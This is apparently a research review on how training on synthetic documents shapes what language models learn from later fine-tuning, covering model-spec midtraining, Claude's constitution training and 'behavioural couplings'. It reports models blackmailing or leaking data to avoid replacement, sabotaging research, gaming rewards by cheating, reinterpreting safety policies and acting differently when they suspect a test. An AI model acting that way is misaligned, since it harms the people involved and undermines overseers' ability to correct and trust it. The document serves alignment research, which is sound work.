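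Training on a small number of contrary examples reduced adherence to the charter more than leaving clauses out did. The researchers fine-tuned GLM-4.5-Air on 8,192 choices in which the ship that the charter favoured was also the most profitable. When the charter and profit later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers repeated the fine-tuning with 164 of the examples changed to favour profit over the charter, the rate fell to 13%. In conversation, the two versions showed equal knowledge of the charter and endorsed it about equally often, so a developer who only asked the model about its values would have missed the change.

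## Documents that change what later training examples teach

In the trading-ship experiment by Baines and colleagues, the ship favoured by the charter was also the more profitable one in every original training choice, so a model could have learned either to follow the charter or to seek profit. The copy trained on documents about dispatchers who followed the charter mostly did the same when the charter and profit later conflicted. Another copy, trained on documents about dispatchers who sought profit and then on the same choices, took the profitable ship 92% of the time.

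Any set of demonstrations fits many dispositions, a problem known as underspecification, so something else must determine which one the model learns. A developer can try to control this in advance with documents that explain what the demonstrations are meant to teach. Documents can also determine it by accident, even if they describe a fictional character that nobody wants the model to imitate.

### What decides between two explanations

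Suppose dispositions A and B could both explain a set of demonstrations D. In the Bayesian terms of the persona selection model, the odds between them after training are

p(A | D) / p(B | D) = [ p(A) / p(B) ] × [ p(D | A) / p(D | B) ]

The first factor on the right gives the odds before the demonstrations, and the last compares how well A and B predict the demonstrations. If both predict them equally well, the last factor is 1 and the odds don't change, however many demonstrations of the same kind the developer adds. The outcome then depends on the earlier odds, which documents can shift.

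The demonstrations still matter, because they rule out dispositions that don't fit. The table uses invented numbers for an assistant that might be thrifty, favour American products, or have no particular tastes. Documents about thrift have already made the thrifty character ten times as probable as the patriotic one. The model then trains on four conversations in which the assistant prefers cream cheese to Brie. An assistant without tastes is a tenth as likely as the others to produce each conversation.

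| Character | Probability after the documents | Relative fit to each conversation | Probability after four conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| No particular tastes | 98.9% | 0.1 | 0.9% |
| Thrifty | 1.0% | 1 | 90.1% |
| Favours American products | 0.1% | 1 | 9.0% |

After training on the documents alone, this model would nearly always act like an ordinary assistant, and a test would barely detect its thrift. After four conversations about cheese, it would mostly act thrifty. Real training doesn't carry out this calculation exactly, so the table illustrates the logic but doesn't predict measured rates.

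The same arithmetic shows how a few unambiguous examples could outweigh many documents. Suppose that in a fifth conversation the assistant picks an expensive American cheese over a cheap imported one, and that the patriotic character is ten times as likely as the other to do this. The two characters are now equally probable. A second such conversation makes the patriotic character ten times as probable as the other.

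### The cheese experiment

Li and colleagues call their method model spec midtraining. Between pretraining and fine-tuning on demonstrations, they train a model on varied synthetic documents about its specification, covering both its requirements and the reasons for them.

In the cheese experiment, researchers wrote two specifications that endorsed the same tastes in cheese. One attributed these tastes to a preference for affordable and accessible things, the other to a preference for things associated with American culture. The researchers trained two copies of the base model Llama 3.1 8B, each on documents about a different specification, and then trained both on identical conversations about cheese.

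The tests covered subjects the conversations had not. The first copy preferred more affordable options in areas such as art, transport and fashion. The second endorsed more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Li and colleagues trained each version four times with different random seeds, so a single lucky run doesn't explain the result. Since the conversations were identical, the difference must come from the documents.

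That leaves open how much the conversations contributed. The documents might have made one model thrifty and the other patriotic by themselves, with the cheese adding little. Baines and colleagues examined this in an approximate reproduction with six models. They scored each model's attachment to a value, T, with and without the documents and with and without the cheese conversations, then calculated

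[ T(documents + cheese) − T(documents) ] − [ T(cheese) − T(neither) ]

The first bracket is the effect of the cheese conversations on a model trained on the documents, and the second is their effect on a model that wasn't. If the documents change what the conversations teach, the result should be above zero.

| Model | Affordability | American values |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | −0.040 | +0.160 |
| Gemma | +0.115 | +0.043 |
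| OLMo | −0.008 | +0.092 |
| Qwen | −0.025 | +0.020 |
| Mistral Nemo | +0.199 | +0.010 |
| Granite | +0.084 | +0.062 |

Six of the twelve results were clearly above zero, Gemma's result for American values was marginal, and the other five were indistinguishable from zero. Baines and colleagues conclude that the effect is small and inconsistent at this scale.

OLMo's positive score of +0.092 can be misleading, because the cheese conversations made the model less patriotic even when it had trained on the documents about American values. The score is positive only because the conversations reduced patriotism more in the copy that hadn't trained on those documents. The reproduction used only one training run per condition and relied on reconstructions of some of the original data and scoring, but it suggests that much of the contrast in the cheese experiment came directly from the documents.

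### An agent that faces replacement

Li and colleagues also applied the method to the agentic misalignment tests, in which an email agent can protect itself by doing something harmful, such as leaking company data. They wrote a specification about self-preservation and protecting goals. In it, they explained how fear of being shut down can distort judgement and why a model with limited knowledge should distrust the idea that the ends justify the means. They also drew on Buddhist ideas of impermanence to encourage the model to be calm about its own ending.

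The demonstrations were single exchanges in which the assistant's answer was consistent with this specification. They contained no tools, long email threads or opportunities for blackmail. For comparison, the researchers trained other copies on the demonstrations alone, which included the assistant's written reasoning. They based this version on deliberative alignment, an OpenAI method that teaches models to reason about their specification. The table gives the average rate of harmful acts.

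| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither documents nor demonstrations | 68% | 54% |
| Demonstrations with reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then demonstrations with reasoning | 5% | 7% |

This is a very large improvement for Qwen2.5. Baines and colleagues confirmed it by testing the released models, where the rate was 48% with demonstrations alone and 3% with documents first. When they trained Qwen2.5 themselves, the rates were 44% and 6%. The advantage for Qwen3 was much smaller. The released Qwen3 models they tested had rates of 14% and 11%, so the documents added little to what the reasoned demonstrations had already achieved.

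The documents also reduced the need for written reasoning in the demonstrations. Both models did better when trained on the documents and then on demonstrations without reasoning than when trained only on demonstrations with reasoning. This could help developers who prefer not to train directly on a model's reasoning because they want to monitor it.

However, the specification addressed the same motives that the tests were designed to provoke. The models had to apply it in a very different setting, but the researchers already knew which failure they wanted to prevent. A developer writing a specification for unknown future situations would not have that advantage.

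### Savings in demonstrations

To measure how many demonstrations the documents could replace, Li and colleagues kept the documents at 41 million tokens and varied the number of demonstrations from 1,250 to 80,000. With the documents, Qwen2.5 needed about a fortieth as many demonstrations to reach a similar rate of harmful acts. Qwen3 needed about a sixtieth as many without written reasoning and about a tenth as many with it.

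These savings don't include the cost of the documents. A developer gains most when machine-written documents are cheap and good demonstrations are scarce, for example because an expert has to check each one.

With enough reasoned demonstrations, the documents no longer gave Qwen3 an advantage, because its rate of harmful acts approached zero with or without them. Either the documents only reduce the number of demonstrations needed, or the test had become too easy to reveal a remaining difference. OpenAI's experiment with stories about good and bad AIs gives some support for the first explanation, because little difference between its models remained after extensive training on reasoning tasks. But unlike the documents, those stories didn't explain a specification, so the two experiments are only loosely comparable.

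### Contrary demonstrations and other training methods

Li and colleagues had reported that documents protected a model against demonstrations that contradicted its specification. Baines and colleagues tested this by replacing some of the good answers with answers that violated the specification. When 2% of the examples were contrary, about 200 out of 10,000, Qwen2.5's rate of harmful acts rose from 6% to 31% with the documents, compared with 65% without them. When 20% were contrary, the rate returned to 67% even with the documents, about the same as without any of this training. Qwen3 was more resistant and returned to its original rate only when 80% of the examples were contrary.

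The disagreement seems to come from the starting rate. In the original chart, Qwen2.5 with the documents began at about 50%, although the same training gives 5% elsewhere in the paper. A model that starts so close to its untrained rate has little room to get worse, so it looks robust.

Familiar motives may also survive contrary examples better than unfamiliar ones. In the trading-ship experiment, mixing in 2% contrary examples cut charter-following from 90% to 13%, but cut profit-seeking only from 92% to 46% in the copy trained on documents about profit. Pretraining text contains many people who seek profit but nobody who follows this invented charter, so profit-seeking may have started with a higher probability in the odds formula.

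The effect of these documents depends on the training method as well as the examples. Baines and colleagues gave Gemma-4-26B-A4B the documents about the charter, then trained it on ambiguous choices. After supervised training, it followed the charter 34 percentage points more often than a control without those documents. After reinforcement learning without written reasoning, the difference was only 8 points, and both models mostly chose profit. When the model reasoned in writing, it often considered the charter's rules, sometimes quoting them word for word, but then chose the profitable ship.

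Another experiment used documents about Python 4, an invented version of the programming language Python. Later training examples demonstrated four of its rules, such as ending every line with two semicolons, but omitted four others, including a third truth value called Perhaps. As the models trained on these examples, they used the four omitted rules less often. For instance, they multiplied matrices with ordinary code instead of the new built-in operator. Omitting a rule from the examples may discourage models from using it, because the examples also show that a programmer can manage without it.

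Documents can also fail to change what bad examples teach. Training that rewards a model for cheating on tasks can make it misbehave much more widely, as if cheating were evidence of a bad character. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tried to remove that implication by first training Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented cheating as compatible with good conduct because it helps developers find and fix flaws. The later training still caused broad misalignment. Baines and colleagues cite work by O'Brien and colleagues (2026) in which midtraining affected which properties spread from later training, though the results were sensitive to the training set-up.

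### Rules, reasons and subrules

If documents can affect what a model learns from examples, it matters what a specification contains. It could explain its rules, on the theory that a model which understands a rule's purpose can apply it to new cases. Or it could add more detailed rules, on the theory that reasons are too vague to constrain a model and precise instructions leave fewer gaps. Li and colleagues note that developers have mostly chosen between these approaches by philosophical argument. They used their method to compare the two.

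The researchers wrote three specifications with the same five core rules. The first gave only the rules, the second added the values and motives behind each rule, and the third divided each rule into many subrules. The two longer specifications were the same length, and the researchers used equal amounts of training data for all three. They then ran the agentic misalignment tests on the two Qwen models.

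Adding either reasons or subrules to the bare rules reduced harmful acts. Li and colleagues also looked for policy misuse, in which a model reinterprets its own safety policy to justify harm.

| Specification | Policy misuse, Qwen2.5-32B | Policy misuse, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Five rules only | 20% | 6% |
| Rules with subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules with reasons | 2% | 0% |

Giving reasons for a rule seems to prevent this failure better than adding detail. A model can search for a gap between subrules, but explaining what the rule is meant to protect leaves it less room to do so. The advantage is clear only for Qwen2.5, because Qwen3 rarely misused its policies under either of the longer specifications.

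The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the documents. Each specification had its own demonstrations, in which the assistant reasoned from that specification's text. The models may therefore have learned to argue from purposes partly from these demonstrations, not only from the documents. The test also used a single set of five rules, so it can't show that reasons are better than subrules in general.

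### OpenAI's reorganised Model Spec

Li and colleagues associate the emphasis on clear rules with OpenAI's Model Spec and the emphasis on judgement with Anthropic's constitution. In October 2026, OpenAI moved some way towards judgement with *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which argues that models need to understand human intentions and values to act well in situations their instructions don't cover.

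The new version of OpenAI's Model Spec groups its guidance under five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It also has a new subsection on how a model should use past conversations and other context to judge what someone wants. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI retired most of the detailed guidance on style, and models should now adapt their style to people's preferences.

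The change may be smaller than it appears. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them philosophically and practically similar. On this reading, the five values are still principles for action, while Anthropic's constitution describes a character. Mowshowitz also objects that the retired "style" guidance covered more than style, since it included sections on loving humanity and being curious.

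The new text limits how freely a model may reason from the purpose behind an instruction. It warns against following instructions only literally, but also against privately deciding what a person "really" wants. If a user is about to send an angry email, for instance, the model can point out that they might regret it, but shouldn't act as if they had decided not to send it.

Some of OpenAI's additions are detailed rules that close loopholes. A model must not get round a prohibition by delegating the forbidden act or doing it indirectly. It must also treat the side effects of its actions as real unless explicitly told otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation. The second rule addresses the kind of reasoning Claude used in its cybersecurity incidents. So OpenAI is combining reasons with subrules, which Li and colleagues didn't test.

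Mowshowitz's main criticism is a case of underspecification. Several different principles would support the answers in many of the new examples, so the examples don't show what OpenAI wants in hard cases. An example can illustrate a value to a human reader or a model in training only if a competing value would have led to a different answer.

How OpenAI will teach the new version is still unclear. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the company says its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec and that it is exploring new training methods. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) note in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* that little independent guidance exists for writing such documents.

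### Behavioural couplings

Documents can also make later training examples teach behaviour that nobody intended. Fine-tuning a model on one behaviour sometimes produces another, as when training a model to sound warmer also makes it more sycophantic. Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) call such a link a behavioural coupling, and in *Behavioral Couplings* they tested whether documents could create one.

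The researchers invented three characters with two traits each. One of them, Ducky, explains science like a friendly rubber duck and persuades people to give up their human friends and rely on it instead. For each character, a language model wrote 1,000 documents, including encyclopedia entries, news articles and excerpts from novels. They mixed these documents with an equal amount of ordinary web text, which gave the character a far larger share of the training text than it would have in normal pretraining.

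They trained Qwen3.5-9B and gpt-oss-20B on the documents, then fine-tuned them on 1,000 questions and answers that showed only one of the traits. For Ducky, these were explanations of science in the duck's voice. They tested the other trait with ten new prompts, such as messages from users upset about a friend, and collected ten answers to each.

The other trait's rate was 0% after training on the documents alone or fine-tuning alone, but after both it ranged from 23% to 93% across the three characters and two models. For example, a model whose fine-tuning covered only cheerful science lessons began urging users to let their friendships drift away.

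The invented table about thrift suggests how this could happen. Ducky is an improbable character for an assistant, so the documents alone have no visible effect. But Ducky is much more likely than an ordinary assistant to answer in a duck's voice, so enough answers in that voice make Ducky, who dislikes human friendships, the best available explanation. Without the documents, no character would connect the duck's voice with that dislike.

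### Checks on the link

To check whether further training of any kind would bring out the second trait, Hahm and colleagues fine-tuned the Qwen model on similar but different behaviours, such as explaining science as Mickey Mouse or a classroom teacher would. The second trait then appeared in 0 to 10% of answers, compared with 49 to 93% after training on the matching behaviour.

Some of this selectivity came from what the documents described. Another character, Acaciawl, loves owls and acacia trees. The instructions for writing its documents included the rule that anyone who prefers a different animal also prefers a different tree, so a model fine-tuned to like cats would have had a reason not to choose acacias. But Ducky's instructions contained no such rule, and its second trait still appeared in at most 4% of answers after training on the other teaching styles.

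The link didn't always work in reverse. Training the model to love acacia trees made it choose owls in every answer, but training it to discourage friendships never produced Ducky's voice. Hahm and colleagues suggest that the ordinary, serious tone of the training answers counted as evidence against that voice. This fits the Bayesian account, since Ducky would be unlikely to give such answers, but they did not test the explanation separately.

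### Chains of linked behaviours

Couplings can also connect traits that no document mentions together. Hahm and colleagues added 1,000 documents that never mentioned ducks or the name Ducky. The documents described an unnamed entity that wants an exclusive relationship with the user and recommends whisky as a birthday present for the user's school classmates, hoping the gift will cause conflict. After training on both sets of documents and then on science lessons in a duck's voice, the model recommended whisky in 64% of answers.

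The researchers made similar chains for the other two characters. They also tried replacing fine-tuning with a system prompt that asked the model for only the first trait. The table gives the results for Qwen3.5-9B.

| Trait requested or trained | Linked trait | Linked trait with a system prompt only | Third trait, after fine-tuning on the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loves owls | Loves acacia trees | 56% | Names Gumi as its favourite city: 100% |
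| Is fascinated by quantum physics and computing | Wants to conquer humanity | 47% | Wants a vast structure built around the star Polaris: 71% |
| Explains things like a rubber duck | Discourages human friendships | 45% | Recommends whisky for classmates: 64% |

A language model checked all 8,098 documents in the three combined sets and found none that described the first and third traits together. A developer who reviewed the documents one at a time could therefore miss the connection between rubber ducks and whisky, even after noticing that both sets were odd.

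The prompt results mean that a coupling can affect a product without further training. A company might tell its science tutor "You are a cheerful rubber duck companion" to make it more charming, and the tutor might then tell lonely children to drop their friends. The same prompts produced the linked traits in 0% of answers from models that hadn't trained on the documents. The rate also varied considerably with the wording of the prompt. Three similar prompts about quantum physics led the model to say it wanted to conquer humanity in 58%, 62% and 21% of answers.

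### Descriptions that lie dormant

The cheese and Ducky experiments both show that a description can have much more effect once an example or a prompt invokes it. Li and colleagues' documents shifted preferences somewhat even without the cheese conversations, but Hahm and colleagues' documents produced no measurable change by themselves.

The subject of the documents may explain this. Li and colleagues wrote about the model they were training, so it needed no further evidence that the description applied to it. The Ducky documents described someone else, and the model was linked to Ducky only when fine-tuning gave it a duck's voice. Neither study varied the subject directly, but this explanation is consistent with the animal-welfare experiment, in which documents worked better when they described AI systems.

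Couplings are hard to find while they are dormant. If developers test a model after document training and find no bad behaviour, they may conclude that the documents were harmless. Hahm and colleagues suggest testing it again under different prompts and after different kinds of fine-tuning. Testing with prompts takes fewer resources, but testers still have to guess which harmless trait will bring out the harmful one. Couplings are also selective, so a test with Mickey Mouse's voice would have revealed little about Ducky.

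Developers may be able to remove a coupling once they know about it. Hahm and colleagues trained the model to give a lower probability to 1,000 answers that showed the unwanted trait, then fine-tuned it on the harmless trait as before. For all three characters, the model learned the harmless trait almost perfectly and never showed the unwanted one. A language model wrote the 1,000 answers, and the researchers could tell it what to write only because they already knew the unwanted trait, such as Ducky's view of friends.

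## Training Claude on documents about its constitution

Most of the researchers who trained models on documents used open models or research copies. Anthropic also trains its commercial models on documents about Claude's constitution. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues describe the experiments that shaped this practice and compare documents with several kinds of training conversation.

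Askell and Carlsmith, the constitution's lead authors, call it the final authority on Anthropic's vision for Claude, and the company aims to keep all its other guidance and training consistent with it. They wrote it mainly for Claude to read, and its listed authors include "several Claude models". Anthropic published the current text in January 2026. According to a LessWrong post announcing the text, it contains almost all of an earlier version, known as the "soul document", and is more than twice as long.

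Kutasov and colleagues mostly used Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the base models behind them. They relied mainly on the agentic misalignment tests, in which an email agent can blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. Both models had finished pretraining before Anthropic published those tests, so their pretraining data couldn't have included descriptions of them.

### Why the Claude 4 models blackmailed

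The researchers considered three explanations for the blackmail. Anthropic's training in good behaviour might have rewarded blackmail by accident. Training in other skills, such as coding, might have had a harmful side effect. Or the safety training might have had gaps, leaving the model to rely on what it had learned in pretraining.

They favour the last explanation. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chats without tools, which are very different from working as an agent that reads company email. On this account, the model treats the test prompt as the opening of a dramatic story about an AI and continues it the way such stories usually go.

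If that is right, a developer can fill the gap with better examples or change what the model falls back on, and Kutasov and colleagues tried both.

### Good decisions with and without reasons

The researchers first trained Sonnet 4 on scenarios very similar to the tests. Claude wrote tens of thousands of these scenarios, each giving an assistant a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. A language model then removed every transcript in which the assistant took the unethical option, and the researchers trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 of the rest. Its average rate of harmful acts fell only from 22% to 15% across tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

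This is a small improvement for training on 10,000 examples of the right decision in situations close to those tested. Selecting the transcripts with Anthropic's preference model, which scores answers during reinforcement learning, worked even worse. The researchers think the preference model of the time was about as bad at judging these situations as Claude was.

Next, the researchers kept the same kind of scenario but added a paragraph about values to the system prompt while Claude wrote its answers. The most effective paragraph described an assistant that admits uncertainty, is deeply opposed to deception, and argues openly for changing rules it finds unjust but leaves the final decision to people. As in context distillation, they deleted the paragraph before training on the answers. The rate of harmful acts fell to about 3%.

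Two of Claude's published answers illustrate the difference. In one, written without the extra paragraph, an AI that assesses damaged fishing boats could sabotage a competitor called NeptunAI. The AI analysed its goals at length and rejected sabotage in a single sentence. In the other, written with the paragraph, an AI could alter the performance data that people would use to judge it. That AI reasoned that this would be falsifying records, criticised the performance measure as inadequate, and planned to object through proper channels. Both AIs made the right decision, but the second explained its reasons far more fully.

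Results were similar when the researchers cut every dataset to 8,000 transcripts, so the gain doesn't seem to come from having more examples. Both datasets also contained only good decisions. The difference therefore lies in how the answers were written, and the ethical reasoning is the most obvious explanation. But the added paragraph could also have changed other things, such as which alternatives the assistant proposed.

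The researchers also trained on well-behaved answers preceded by a prompt describing an assistant that would stop at nothing to achieve its goals. They say this lowers the rate of harmful acts further because the prompt itself encourages such acts. The method is a form of inoculation prompting, which adds a line during training asking for or permitting an unwanted behaviour.

### Advice to people in difficult situations

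Training a model on scenarios close to a test can improve its score without fixing its behaviour in other situations. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such scenarios, and the model's blackmail rate was close to zero. In situations very different from those scenarios, however, it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on them.

Kutasov and colleagues therefore looked for training data that didn't resemble the tests. The best set they found consisted of conversations in which a user faces the dilemma and Claude gives advice. The user has a reasonable goal and could reach it by breaking a norm or getting round oversight.

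In one example the researchers picked at random, a security architect for a power grid wants to let software respond to attacks with less human approval. Staff must authorise any defensive step that affects more than 10% of the network's capacity, and attackers are exploiting the delay. The architect asks whether to raise the limit to 20% or 25%. Claude declines to choose a number, because the decision should involve operations teams, executives and perhaps regulators. It suggests letting the software act immediately when the effects are small and reversible, and requiring a person's approval when a step could seriously disrupt supply.

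Claude produced these conversations in stages:

1. It divided the constitution into sections and invented difficult situations for each.
2. It drafted the user's message.
3. It reviewed the message and rewrote it, for example to make it sound more like a real person.
4. It answered under a system prompt that encouraged it to follow the constitution.
5. It reread the whole conversation alongside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrote the answer to fit that section as closely as possible.

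The table compares the results for Sonnet 4.

| Additional training | Amount of data | Harmful acts |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Refusals in scenarios like the tests | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, answered with a paragraph about values | 29 million tokens | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

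Training on the advice worked as well as training on the larger set of test-like scenarios, using about a twenty-eighth as much data. Kutasov and colleagues elsewhere describe the result as a reduction to zero, but their figures for individual stages imply a rate of about 1%.

Nearly all the benefit depended on the last stage, in which the answers were rewritten. When the researchers skipped that stage, the rate was 19%, hardly better than with no additional training. When they skipped the rewriting of the user's messages, it was 2%, which was within the margin of error. The unrevised answers already came from a model with a prompt about the constitution, so prompting a model to follow a description and training on its first attempt was evidently not enough here, although a similar method had worked well on scenarios close to the tests.

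The advice also changed the reasons Sonnet 4 gave during the tests. Before this training, models that chose blackmail often called it an ethical grey area and argued that their assigned goal justified it. In a published example from after the training, the model considered five options, including blackmail and gossip about the executive's affair. It concluded that the company's decision was legitimate and that it should comply. These explanations appeared in the visible answer because the researchers had turned off the model's separate reasoning mode.

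The model trained on advice also did best overall on an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers a wider range of misbehaviour. This is better evidence of a broad disposition than the blackmail rate alone.

The advice was closer to the tests than its format suggests. When generating it, the researchers told Claude that they were worried about models taking extreme action to advance their own interests, and asked for principles relevant to that problem. In the resulting conversations, someone else faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice, but many of them taught the same principle that the tests measured. The experiment shows that a model trained to apply a principle when advising others can also apply it when acting itself. It gives less reason to expect improvement on problems that nobody had in mind when writing the data.

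### Documents and stories about Claude

Better examples fill gaps in safety training, and documents can change a model's default behaviour in the gaps that remain. To produce the documents, Claude listed about a hundred types, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, divided each into subtypes, such as a French podcast known for its scepticism about AI progress, and wrote several documents for each subtype. Another copy of Claude reviewed and rewrote each document, and a final check removed those that didn't fit the constitution.

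The researchers wanted some of the documents to criticise the constitution. However, any quotation from Claude had to be consistent with the constitution, in case the model learned to imitate a bad example. The documents also had to avoid invented facts about the wider world, because the model could learn those too.

Some documents described Claude, and others described AI systems in general. A third kind said that an AI which follows the constitution in one respect also follows it in others. These were meant to link Claude's behaviours, so that training it in one good habit would bring out the rest. But the most effective documents either imitated ordinary web text or discussed the constitution freely, as a student might in a report on their country's constitution. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that discussion lets a model explore the details instead of treating them as orders.

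Researchers trained a base model on documents about the constitution and then on a small, general set of conversations. A document mixture of more than 300 million tokens, including some stories, reduced the blackmail rate from over 60% to 25%, and the rate was still falling at 350 million tokens. A large set with more emphasis on stories reduced it from 65% to 19%.

These percentages can't be compared directly with those for the advice. They cover only blackmail, and the models started from a far higher rate because they had received much less training as assistants than Sonnet 4. They do show that text about an AI's character can prevent most of the blackmail without any demonstrations of an agent refusing to commit it. This supports the strong claim that describing a behaviour can be enough to instil it, but the model learned the described behaviour only partly, since it still chose blackmail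 in 19% of runs.

In an early experiment, the researchers gave a base model the constitution and the opening of a document that presented what followed as a story by Claude about a superintelligent AI, and the model continued the document. Training on 14 million tokens of these openly fictional stories significantly reduced harmful acts, although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail or similar temptations.

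A later set of about 12,000 stories portrayed what the researchers call good mental health. Their characters set boundaries, handled self-criticism and stayed calm in difficult conversations, and the narration described their thoughts and feelings. Adding these stories to the other documents reduced harmful acts by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether the psychological themes were necessary, or whether any stories about kind and ethical AIs would have worked.

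In the experiments by Tice and colleagues, classic novels rewritten to include kind AIs had much less effect than documents about specific choices. Anthropic's stories may have worked better because more of their text was about how a character makes decisions. The two studies used different models and tests, so this is only a guess.

### The same content as documents and as conversations

A developer could also teach the constitution through conversations in which a user asks about Claude's values and Claude explains them. To compare the two formats, Kutasov and colleagues converted documents into conversations by having Claude write a question that a lightly rephrased version of each document would answer. They did this for several styles of document, including some about what Anthropic wants from Claude and others about how Claude tends to behave.

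Documents worked better than conversations in every style on tests of factual recall and of whether the model made things up. On open-ended questions about values, they seemed only slightly better. This comparison is better evidence about the effect of format than the animal welfare experiment, in which the documents contained far more text than the conversations.

Kutasov and colleagues suggest that documents work better because models learn facts mainly from documents in pretraining, and learn from conversations how to use those facts. If a model trains on a conversation in which the assistant gives unfamiliar information, it could learn that the information is true, or that the assistant makes up answers on this subject. A document is less likely to teach the second lesson. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers acknowledge that they don't fully understand the effect.

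The comparison doesn't show that documents generally work better than demonstrations. In both formats the model learned a description of its values, and in the conversations the assistant had no difficult decisions to make. The advice dataset also used conversations, and it was very effective.

### Knowing the constitution and acting on it

A model could learn to recite the constitution without following it. To check for this, Kutasov and colleagues compared many experimental models trained on different mixtures and amounts of documents. Models that remembered more of the constitution also gave better answers to open-ended questions and blackmailed less often. They conclude that the models had to some extent internalised the text.

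The correlation is encouraging but doesn't establish that knowledge caused the good conduct. Some models had trained on more documents, which could have improved recall and behaviour separately. A stronger test would hold the amount of text constant and vary how well the models remembered it. Conduct can also differ when knowledge doesn't, as in the trading-ship experiment by Baines and colleagues, where two models knew the charter equally well but followed it at very different rates.

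### What reinforcement learning preserved

Kutasov and colleagues then tested whether the improvement lasted through reinforcement learning. They prepared four versions of a small model in the Haiku class:

- one trained only on general conversations and agent tasks, mostly in areas such as mathematics and coding
- one trained on constitution documents, then on the same general data
- one trained on the documents, then on high-quality examples of avoiding harm
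- one trained on the documents, then on high-quality answers about its values and beliefs

All four models went through reinforcement learning in environments that reward harmless behaviour. The advantage from the documents and the better conversations persisted on the blackmail tests, the questions about the constitution and a lightweight version of the automated assessment. The researchers report that the documents also worked well with the later training and produced a better final model.

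This goes further than the animal-welfare experiment, in which ordinary conversations soon removed the documents' advantage. Anthropic's much larger set of documents may explain the difference.

But reinforcement learning for harmlessness is an easy test of whether the effect lasts, because it rewards behaviour that the constitution also encourages. Training that rewards a model for passing coding tests might do more damage, since a model can earn that reward by cheating. Kutasov and colleagues also use this experiment to argue that the original blackmail didn't come from harmful side effects of other training, but it can't settle that question because they left most of that training out of the run.

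OpenAI's experiment with stories about good and bad AIs came closer to the harder test, and the stories made no significant difference to agents' average behaviour. Anthropic's results are consistent with OpenAI's suggestion that documents explaining a specification might work better, but nobody has trained models on each kind of document and then given them the same later training.

Kutasov and colleagues also made a change that added no new description of good conduct. They took reinforcement-learning environments in which users make harmful requests and kept those requests the same, but wrote longer, more varied system prompts and added definitions of tools that the model never needed. Performance on the blackmail, sabotage and framing tests then improved somewhat faster, even though the model still wasn't acting as an agent. Apparently the safety training carried over better to situations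 with tools when its prompts also mentioned tools.

### A different name and a different answer

The researchers found two signs that a model can learn about Claude without fully identifying with it. One came from a test in which an AI working on cancer research can sabotage a project. Sonnet 4 behaved badly much more often when the AI had a randomly chosen name than when it was named Claude, though the rate was still quite high with the name Claude.

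On the persona selection model, a name is evidence about which character the model should play. "Claude" points to the character Anthropic trained, while another name makes the model more likely to play a character like the AIs of science fiction. This is one reason the researchers wrote stories about well-behaved AIs in general as well as documents about Claude. The effect matters in practice because a company may give an assistant built on Claude a different name. But the experiment used Sonnet 4, so it doesn't show how strongly a new name affects later models trained on the stories.

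The other sign appeared after document training, when the researchers asked the model open-ended questions about values, worded in two ways: "what does Claude think" and "what do you think". The model's scores differed between the two, which suggests that it had learned some of the constitution as information about somebody called Claude. The gap remained when later training included high-quality answers in line with the constitution, and it was still present in Claude Opus 4.5.

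This gap might arise partly because Anthropic requires most of the documents to discuss Claude from a third party's perspective, so the model has to learn both what Claude is like and that it is Claude. Kutasov and colleagues don't test this explanation, and they leave closing the gap to future research.

### Adherence to the constitution in later models

Anthropic says it will report openly where Claude's behaviour departs from the constitution, for example in its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. *Constitutional Adherence*, an outside summary of the method used for Claude Mythos Preview, describes how the company measures these departures. One model is briefed on 40 areas in which behaviour that follows the constitution differs from that of a generic well-behaved assistant. It creates situations in which the model under test must choose between the two behaviours.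 The results are scored on 15 dimensions, from −3 for a clear violation to +3.

This is a demanding way to measure fidelity, because a model can't score well just by being polite. According to a companion page to that summary, Mythos Preview scored low on hard constraints compared with the other dimensions. Hard constraints are the constitution's absolute limits and are among its easiest parts to state. A low score could mean that the model crossed a limit, or that it treated a harmless request as if the request crossed one. The companion page also notes a circularity in Claude's assessment of the constitution, since training on the constitution helped form the values Claude uses to judge it.

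Results for newer models are mixed. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model follows the constitution better than Sonnet 4.6 and takes risky actions on its own initiative less often. However, Sonnet 5 was slightly more susceptible to harmful system prompts, and it was less aligned overall than recent Opus and Mythos models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes tests of the model as an agent without the extra safeguards Anthropic uses in its products. Of the models tested, Opus 5.5 helped most often with legitimate security work but refused malicious requests least often.

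A model that suspects it is being tested may also behave differently from usual, although the constitution asks Claude to act consistently whether or not anyone is testing it. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal states to look for cases where awareness of a test affected a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found such cases in 43% of transcripts from its automated audit, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5.

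That post criticises Anthropic for saying little or nothing about how the choices changed. Earlier evidence is mixed. Claude blackmailed far less often when it thought the scenario was a test, but Claude models attacked real computer systems partly because they treated those systems as simulated. Without knowing the direction of the change, a reader can't tell whether a good audit score is too high or too low. The 43% figure, if correct, is also direct evidence that Claude doesn't reliably follow one of the constitution's clearest requests.

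### A more sceptical view from Anthropic

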